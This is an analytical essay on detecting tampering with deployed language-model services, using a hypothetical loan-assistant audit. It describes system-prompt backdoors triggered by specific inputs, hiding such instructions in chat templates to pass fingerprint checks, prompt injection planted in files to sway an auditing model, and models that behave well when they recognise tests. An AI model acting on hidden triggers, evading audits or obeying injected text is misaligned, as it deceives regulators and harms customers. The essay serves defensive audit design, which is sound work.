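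| Evaluator | Clean answers accepted | Tampered systems' answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Strict rules | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators are worse at detecting tampering. The figures support a weaker claim, because the two judges, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-nano, also accepted more of the clean answers than the standard rules did. The gap between clean and tampered systems was slightly wider for Qwen3-8B (10.6 points) than for the standard rules (9.0 points). It was narrowest for GPT-5-nano (5.6 points), but that small 2025 model ran with minimal reasoning.

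The more basic problem is that the evaluators checked whether answers were acceptable, and most of the tampered systems' answers were acceptable. Asking directly about tampering did not help. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to look for signs that a system had departed from its declared policy, it flagged 54.0 per cent of the clean answers and 52.6 per cent of those produced with a tampered prompt.

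A repeated test did detect changes that its tasks happened to cover. For example, the version that edited finished text failed every task about secrets and more than half of those about policy. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one was also fairly visible, since the strict rules then accepted only 38.3 per cent of answers. In the loan audit, questions designed to compare men and women could easily miss a change that affects only customers who ask about early repayment.

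### Tampering that waits for a trigger

In a further experiment, Su and colleagues added a malicious instruction to the system prompt that took effect only when a user's message contained a trigger. On ordinary tasks, which didn't contain the trigger, every decision matched the clean system's. The share of harmful outputs, in which the assistant broke its policy or revealed a secret, was also the same, at 13.3 per cent. The researchers then tried 58 new probes containing the trigger, and 81 per cent of the outputs were harmful.

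A second run gave 79 per cent. In the same role, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave 48 per cent and a larger Qwen model gave 100 per cent, while at least 96.6 per cent of ordinary decisions still matched. The more capable models seem to have followed the hidden instruction more reliably, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

Suppose the loan provider passes its audit in March and in April adds an instruction that applies only when a customer names a rival lender. If none of the regulator's 500 questions names one, repeating them will give the same result as in March. Fresh questions help only if they contain the trigger. If one fresh question in 1,000 names a rival, a new set of 500 has about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one. The regulator can improve its chances by basing its questions on what real customers write, because a trigger has to appear in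 many customers' messages to harm many customers. This doesn't help if the trigger is a customer's account or a secret code.

Su and colleagues also prove that if a tampered system and a clean one give the same distribution of outputs on the test questions, no number of answers to those questions can distinguish them. They present the trigger experiment as an example, but matching decisions are weaker evidence than identical outputs. Two replies can reach the same decision in different words, and even if all 120 decisions match, the true mismatch rate could be as high as 2.5 per cent. The malicious instruction was also in the model's context for every answer, with or without the trigger, so a test of wording or token probabilities might have detected it, as the rank-based test detected added instructions in earlier experiments. A regulator that repeats an audit should keep the full text of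 the first replies so that it can compare wording as well as scores.

### Checking the parts of the system

Su and colleagues had more success checking the system's parts than its answers. They recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of each part of the clean system in a list called a manifest, then later compared the running system with that list. This check rejected all six tampered versions and the one with the trigger. It also identified which part had changed, which a fall in a test score cannot show.

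The perfect result partly reflects the test's design, because the manifest listed every part that was tampered with. Su and colleagues therefore also changed things the manifest left out. Raising the temperature changed a third of the outputs. Adding an instruction to the chat template, the fixed text that formats each conversation for the model, changed 77.5 per cent of them. The fingerprints still matched in both cases.

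When the researchers moved the trigger-dependent instruction into the chat template, the system passed both the manifest check and the ordinary tasks, but 86 per cent of the triggered probes produced harmful output. Fingerprinting the template, or the complete text that the model receives, would detect this change. The check also reports a mismatch when the system prompt is harmlessly reworded, so somebody has to review every mismatch to decide whether it matters.

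Su and colleagues measured the fingerprints on systems they controlled. In an audit, the provider would usually supply the fingerprints, and it could keep reporting the old ones after changing the system, as it could falsify any software check run on its own machine. Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues had already raised this objection for cloud image classifiers in *PublicCheck* (2022). They assumed that the provider might alter the deployed model, publish a false fingerprint and try to recognise the queries meant to detect the change.

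Their solution was to query the classifier with ordinary-looking pictures that lie close to the border between two categories, where a small change to the model tends to change the answer. They report detecting every modification they tested with fewer than ten queries. Chauvin and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models, using prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the response. They tried it on 131 live endpoints and easily found such prompts for most of them.

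Border queries detect a change without relying on the provider's word, but they do not identify its cause. They also fail if the provider recognises them and sends them to the old model. Attestation, or a proof tied to each reply, can make the fingerprints trustworthy, provided they cover every part of the system that affects the answer.

### How often live services change

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often commercial services change. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to endpoints that report token probabilities and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers and flagged a change only if the shift was large and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation.

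The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of these also appeared on another version of the same service, so the number of separate events may be 35. They observed the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, which gives 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at this rate, an endpoint that passed an audit would have about a 19 per cent chance of changing within three months and a 58 per cent chance within a year. The rate varied between providers, from 2.2 changes a year at Fireworks to none on 19 OpenAI endpoints.

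The number of harmful changes is unknown. In one suspected change, the probabilities had stayed the same, so it was probably a superficial difference in how the service converted tokens into text. However, the strict threshold would have missed small changes, and a one-letter request would not set off most triggers. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

The researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. An auditor without a contractual right to an explanation would probably have learned just as little.

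### Surveys of resold models

Most other surveys of live services compare a service with a reference over a short period. They can show that a service differs from what its seller claims, but not whether it changed or was different from the start.

*Model Equality Testing* found that 11 of 31 endpoints differed from Meta's published Llama weights in the summer of 2024, though the paper is now mainly of historical interest. To keep false alarms rare, it failed an endpoint only if its replies differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions in at least half of ten repeated tests, each at a 1 per cent significance level. Some differences were large. For example, Perplexity's version of the smaller Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together, one of only two companies that disclosed changes affecting the output, passed every test even though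 it used reduced precision.

Three papers from 2026 studied companies that resell access to other developers' models. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues) examined ten gateways, services that offer many developers' models through one interface. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) studied "shadow APIs", which do not disclose where their replies come from and sell access to closed models in regions where the developers do not offer it. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues) audited resellers by asking obscure factual questions to which the genuine model gives a stable answer, including questions it always gets wrong in the same way.

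| Audit | Endpoints | Reference | Result | False-alarm control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5 at nine gateways | OpenAI's own API | The test recognised between 13% and 97% of replies as GPT-5 | It recognised 97% of OpenAI's own replies |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24, at three resellers | Developers' own APIs | 11 (46%) matched a different model, and 3 more were unusually far from the reference | The test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases in a controlled trial |
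| Fang and colleagues | 28, on six platforms | The same models from a fixed, named provider | 7 (25%) differed | No false alarms in 16 retests of genuine models, or in 28 later ones |

The percentages in the table measure different things. Lin and colleagues report the share of replies that their classifier recognised, but give no rule for deciding when an endpoint fails. At four of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share was below 75 per cent. Those gateways may have sent some requests to another model, but added instructions or other processing might also have confused the classifier. Fang and colleagues list the classifier method as untested against such differences.

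Lin and colleagues also ran 25-turn conversations to test whether the models retained what a user had told them. At one gateway, GPT-4o mini passed the memory check at turn 24 in four runs out of five, compared with one out of five on OpenAI's own service. This is an unexplained difference from the model the gateway claimed to sell, even if a customer might welcome it.

Zhang and colleagues' test has a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, so they would expect fewer than one failure among 24 honest endpoints. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the 11 failures they found. Cost-cutting doesn't fit all 11, because four matched a larger or newer model than the one claimed, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. For those four, a mix-up between versions or an error in the test seems at least as likely. Other failures look like downgrades, including two endpoints sold as GPT-5 that most resembled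 GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

The identity test also passed services that behaved very differently from the original. It matched all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the right model, but they answered only about 37 per cent of medical examination questions correctly, against 84 per cent on Google's own service. The three scores were so similar that the resellers may have shared a supplier or setting, but Zhang and colleagues say such evidence cannot establish the cause. They also stress that a mismatch does not establish that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

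The evidence against the seven endpoints that Fang and colleagues flagged varies in strength. Two were close to the threshold. There were no false alarms in 44 retests, but the true rate could still be as high as 6.6 per cent, which would produce about two false alarms among the 28 endpoints. The evidence was strongest against a platform whose versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from the reference answers 48 and 44 per cent of the time. The genuine models disagreed with their own earlier answers 4 and 1 per cent of the time.

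On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, Fang and colleagues flagged five of the cheaper offers and one of the more expensive ones. One would expect this pattern if sellers were substituting cheaper models to save money, though a cheaper offer might also come with different settings.

A reseller's substitution is not evidence about the original developer. If a reseller sells another model under the name GPT-5, OpenAI did not supply the replies, and the sale may damage OpenAI's reputation. These audits also used the developer's service, or another named provider's, as the reference for comparison, so they could not have detected a substitution in that service. If the loan assistant's supplier buys through a reseller and fails an identity test, the regulator should test the developer's own API before concluding anything about the developer.

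### Three documented cases

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted using the software.

The case shows that a manufacturer can build a product to pass official tests and behave differently in use, without changing anything after the test. The same software ran in the laboratory and on the road, so comparing software fingerprints would not have detected the difference in behaviour. Measurements during ordinary driving detected it. The equivalent for a language model is to test through accounts and questions that the provider cannot tell from a customer's.

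When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement gave a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. LMArena said in a statement on 8 April that this version, which differed from the public one, was customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer (both quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version to its ranking and changed its rules.

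heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* is less damning than its title. It points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental, although without saying that the results did not apply to the freely available model. The case therefore establishes that a genuine score can belong to a version the public does not get. It is not an example of a secret change after a test, because the two versions differed from the beginning. A report that identified the exact version tested would have let readers see the mismatch.

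The third case did involve a change to a live system. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, and the chatbot began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI called the modification unauthorised and said it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

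The person who made the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that the company did not disclose who was responsible. It was most likely an insider, since xAI responded with new checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues count three such incidents with Grok in 2025, and say that xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

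The Grok case shows that one edit to a deployed system's instructions can change what it tells the public while the model's weights stay the same. An auditor who had fingerprinted only the weights would have found nothing wrong. xAI began publishing its system prompts so that outsiders could review each change. Publication makes authorised changes visible, but a person who bypasses the review can change the live prompt without updating the published copy, so somebody also has to check that the two match.

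## Audit arrangements and what they can detect

Someone has to compare Grok's live prompt with the published one, or the loan assistant's June advice with its March advice. What that person may see and publish depends on an agreement with the provider. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

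The terms of an audit also show what kind of provider it was designed for. An auditor who expects the provider to be honest but careless can take its documents at face value, while one who expects deception needs evidence that the provider could not have altered.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines more of the company. The last column of the table shows how the levels would apply to the loan audit, as inferred from their descriptions.

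| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests a particular system, largely on the basis of what the company provides | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline | The provider describes one model and serves another |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | The provider shows genuine records but leaves out the damaging ones |
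| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible | A careful deception that keeps the records consistent |
| AAL-4 | Rules out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible | Deception too small to matter, and changes after the audit |

In January 2026, no feasible audit could rule out that the company was deceiving the auditor about something important. Even a small deception can be important, for example if changing three of the regulator's 500 answers turns a fail into a pass.

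Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to information ranging from the model's internals and training to computing budgets, governance records and interviews with staff, with more access for higher levels of assurance. If some information is too sensitive to leave the company's premises, a few auditors could read it there under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. The summary is a weaker safeguard if the company's own model writes it, because the auditor then depends on the product being audited.

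Their proposals also cover auditors' incentives. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and industry, and standard contract terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. A supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### Grading evidence by the attacker it survives

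An assurance level describes a whole audit, but an auditor also has to decide how far to trust each record. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary that could not have altered it unnoticed. They developed the scale for AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision, but it also fits the loan assistant.

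| Grade | Type of record | Adversary it survives | Example in the loan audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account | None | The assistant writes that it ignored the borrower's gender |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The AI system | The provider's server records each question and reply |
| 2 | Logs whose fingerprints an outside witness holds | A provider that changes records after committing to them | The provider sends a fingerprint of each day's log to the regulator |
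| 3 | Records from attested hardware or cryptographic proofs | A provider that fabricates records before committing to them | Protected hardware signs each reply as the model produces it |

Giving an auditor more access does not raise the grade of the evidence. An auditor who can read every file on the provider's server still has only grade 1 evidence if the provider could have edited the files beforehand.

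Grade 2 depends on a tamper-evident log. In its simplest form, the log works like this:

1. The provider calculates a fingerprint of the first question and reply.
2. For every later exchange, it calculates a new fingerprint from the exchange and the previous fingerprint together.
3. At the end of the day, it sends the latest fingerprint to an outside witness.

If the provider later edits exchange 200 of 500, every fingerprint from the 200th onwards changes, and the last one no longer matches the witness's copy. Large logs use a Merkle tree of fingerprints, which lets an auditor check that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries with only about 20 fingerprints. Browsers rely on public logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

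The log protects an entry only after the witness has received the fingerprint. If fingerprints are sent daily, the provider has up to 24 hours to rewrite a reply. It can also log a false reply from the start. Grade 3 is meant to exclude such fabrication, but Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the witness and the hardware are sound, and this assumption is doubtful in a data centre the provider owns.

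Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the auditor's independence from the company in the same way. Self-review scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, and a separate organisation that the company pays scores 2. An auditor scores 3 only if it has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the company.

A further scale covers auditors that are themselves AI systems, because two systems built on the same model tend to miss the same faults. Suppose the audited system and the AI auditor each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation ρ. The probability that both miss it is

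*p*<sup>2</sup> + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two auditors each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a fault, both miss it 4 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, 12 per cent when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, and 20 per cent when their errors coincide completely. Adding similar auditors helps little, because a group of *n* auditors is equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two.

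The overall grade is the lowest of the three. In a worked example, an internal audit of an AI agent uses a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, and finds 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle see. That figure is calculated from assumed inputs rather than measured. One assumption is that 90 per cent of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent. For half the types of fault, the audit finds nothing, whatever share of those misses has a common cause and however reliably the team reports faults.

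### Intact records that mislead

A record can be secure against every attacker on the scale and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements by a verification services company that examined its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its maximum. A fingerprint of such a record is correct, and protected hardware could sign it, but it does not cover the rest of the page.

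The same company found 298 pages whose fingerprint had changed between visits. In 294 cases the page's length stayed the same, so comparing only lengths would have missed nearly every change.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to carry a statement of its scope, covering whether the observation finished, which population the record came from, and what the collector left out and why. If a loan provider's log covers the website but not the mobile app, even a perfect log can support conclusions only about the website. If the provider doesn't disclose what the log covers, a regulator can draw conclusions only about the entries it contains.

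According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, Britain's 2026 risk-management toolkit for AI in the public sector calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" and for logs that make a system auditable. The toolkit does not specify how independent the testers must be or how much a log proves. A provider could apparently satisfy it by using another of its own teams and keeping the log on its own server, an arrangement that would score 1 on both scales.

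### METR's access to Anthropic

Large AI developers have recently let some outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from an early trial. It studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.

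On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic argued that it could not publish all safety-relevant information, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that outsiders could examine this information and publish their conclusions.

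Anthropic gives METR unusually generous audit terms, which Сизов (2026) quotes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a report and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

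METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research and had broader redaction terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

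The difference may be because the work began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower categories. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

Inside access revealed something that no test of the public product could have shown. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described AI's speed-up of its research as considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and described that figure as more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

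METR also disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is good evidence that the evaluators could publish an unwelcome conclusion. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, since they cannot examine most of the evidence behind its wider assessment.

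### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access depends on the task. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the plans in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed, in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and it is further from an audit than the other three projects.

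Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

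Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves these staff, supplies their devices and decides any requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which of these requests OpenAI granted or refused. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

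| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and earlier transcripts |
| What the company can remove from a report | Narrow preset categories under the October terms; any non-public information in the November studies | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
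| What the assessor can say about limits | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because they are voluntary, but regards them as a retreat from the pledge.

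Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but if the problem is misleading loan advice, a delay would leave customers relying on the assistant after the provider knew about it.

### What an assessor inside the company could notice

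None of these agreements was written for the loan regulator's problem, so their value against the four classes of attack can only be inferred. They seem most useful against guessing. When a developer substitutes one of its own models, an outside auditor has only the developer's API as a reference. An assessor with access to the original model could compare its replies with those that customers get. But OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so none of the four teams is clearly assigned to make that comparison.

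An assessor inside the company has no special access to a reseller's servers or the outside network, and would probably miss interception there. Because the assessor works on the company's devices, it is also hard to keep test questions secret from the company.

The prospects of detecting host-level attacks are mixed. An assessor who reads monitoring records and talks to engineers could well notice an employee or an AI agent interfering with a test. But if the company itself had altered those records, they would be grade 1 evidence, and by the lowest-grade rule the whole audit would score no more than 1, however independent the assessor was.

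An assessor on site could notice planned changes to the product, but would not see what happens after a six-week visit ends. The main benefit of on-site access is that assessors can examine a model earlier in its life. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss harm that a model does inside the company, weaknesses in the company's procedures, and models that behave well because they recognise a test.

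These arrangements are therefore good at detecting carelessness and overconfidence, but less good at detecting deliberate deception. A company determined to deceive would also be unlikely to volunteer for an assessment.

### When detection can replace prevention

A regulator that cannot prevent an attack may be able to accept the risk if it would detect the attack. For this to work, the attacker must be unable to alter the evidence, the records must cover the affected customers, the regulator must discover the attack in time to act, and the attacker must face a consequence.

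In the loan audit, the provider does not control the regulator's copies of 500 signed replies, but these cover only the regulator's questions. A log of every customer's reply, with fingerprints held by a witness, would cover much more. The provider might leave some replies out, so customers need signed receipts to check against the log. If the provider omits 1 per cent of replies at random, checking 300 receipts reveals at least one omission with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent.

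How early an audit must detect a problem depends on the harm. If borrowers can cancel a loan within two weeks, an audit can help them avoid the damage only if it finds the problem within that time. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the method to the speed of change. Periodic audits suit matters that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, while an incident or a new release should trigger a review. Automated monitoring should run continuously on the API and its configuration.

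Brundage and colleagues also want governments to build audits into public purchasing and to clarify how insurance covers AI risks. A provider that failed an audit might then lose government contracts or find insurance harder to get, even if no law punished it.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the loan provider would gain $2 million by serving the cheaper model and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. If it keeps the gain either way, cheating pays on average unless 20 per cent of the penalty is more than $2 million. The penalty must therefore exceed 2/0.2 = $10 million. In general, for a gain *G*, a probability of punishment *p* and a penalty *F*, deterrence requires

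*F* > *G*/*p*

The penalty includes everything the provider loses through exposure, such as customers and its licence. If the regulator also takes back the $2 million, the rest of the penalty only has to exceed $8 million.

Deterrence depends on how likely the provider thinks it is to be punished. If it believes that the regulator will catch it only 5 per cent of the time, the penalty has to exceed $40 million. Detection without proof does little to deter the provider. If the regulator detects the substitution 20 per cent of the time but can prove only half of those cases, the probability of punishment is 10 per cent and the penalty has to exceed $20 million. Signed replies and witnessed logs make punishment more likely even if they reveal no additional cheating.

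False accusations also weaken deterrence, because honest providers risk the penalty too. If honest providers face a 5 per cent chance of punishment and cheats face 20 per cent, cheating raises the risk by only 15 percentage points. To deter cheating that gains $2 million, the penalty has to exceed $2 million/0.15, or about $13.3 million. Honest providers would then pay an average of about $670,000 per audit in penalties. A regulator therefore cannot make up for an unreliable test just by raising fines.

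More frequent checks reduce the penalty needed to deter cheating. If the $2 million accumulates evenly over a year and the regulator checks every quarter, each quarter of cheating earns $500,000. If each check has an independent 20 per cent chance of catching the cheating, a penalty above $2.5 million makes every further quarter of cheating unprofitable on average.

A small provider may be unable to pay a large enough fine. If it has only $4 million to lose, a $10 million fine deters it no more than a $4 million fine, and the regulator would need a better than even chance of catching it. The regulator could instead require a deposit or insurance before the provider starts serving customers.

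### Where penalties fail

The calculation compares the provider's gain with its loss and leaves out the harm to everyone else. If bad advice costs borrowers $50 million, a penalty of just over $10 million should deter a provider that calculates correctly. A provider that misjudges its chances may cheat anyway, and the penalty would then cover only about a fifth of the damage. Money might compensate some borrowers, but it cannot undo a death or recall dangerous instructions a model has given out. The regulator therefore needs to prevent such failures where even one would be intolerable.

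Penalties also come too late for leaked audit questions and stolen model weights, which stay exposed whatever happens to the culprit.

Some attackers have little to fear from the penalty. A saboteur may accept exposure, and a bribed employee weighs the bribe against personal punishment, not the company's fine. A fine also might not deter the AI models that Apollo is investigating at OpenAI, though it could give OpenAI a reason to control any model that undermines the company's monitoring.

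### A design that tolerates an attack

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes an audit design that leaves one attack possible and relies on the evidence it would leave behind. The design lets an outsider ask questions about private files without seeing them. A language model in protected hardware reads the files and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". In the loan audit, the regulator could ask whether the assistant's instructions mention the borrower's gender:

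1. The provider calculates a fingerprint of every file and signs the list.
2. The regulator sends its question to the auditing model.
3. The auditing model searches and reads the files through a simple interface that the provider runs.
4. The model's software and the provider both add each request and result to a chain of fingerprints and sign it.
5. The provider signs the verdict before the regulator receives it.

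Limiting the number of questions an auditor can ask protects the provider. Each question has four possible answers, so an answer reveals at most 2 bits, and 40 answers reveal at most 80 bits. That is far too few to reconstruct a model or a 256-bit key.

The remaining attack is prompt injection, in which the provider hides text in its files that causes the auditing model to give a favourable verdict. Rowstron accepts that this may succeed, because the model has to read the files to audit them. But the provider must plant the text before the audit starts. If it changes a file later, the fingerprint no longer matches and the audit stops. Even if the attack works, the provider has signed a record of the file containing the hidden text, and the regulator could use that record in a legal or contractual dispute.

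Rowstron expects an audit to have a high probability of catching a dishonest provider, partly because the regulator can ask whether any file contains suspicious instructions. The experiments, which used 21 public codebases from published research, don't test this. The system had to judge, among other things, whether each codebase implemented a given paper. When Rowstron paired every codebase with a wrong paper, the system rejected all 21. However, 18 of the 63 answers to three other questions, about matters such as code quality, changed even though the code was the same. A regulator who saw one surprising answer could not tell whether it came from an attack or from ordinary inconsistency. The prototype only emulated the protected hardware and sent the files' contents to an outside company's model.

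The design only partly meets the conditions for detection. The signatures prevent the provider from rewriting the record, but they cover only the files it chose to submit, which may differ from those that run the live assistant. Detection also depends on someone becoming suspicious, because the regulator sees only one-word answers, not the text that led to them. Both sides receive the detailed report in encrypted form, but only the provider has the key. The regulator would therefore need a contract or law that requires the provider to decrypt the report on demand and treats a refusal as a failed audit.
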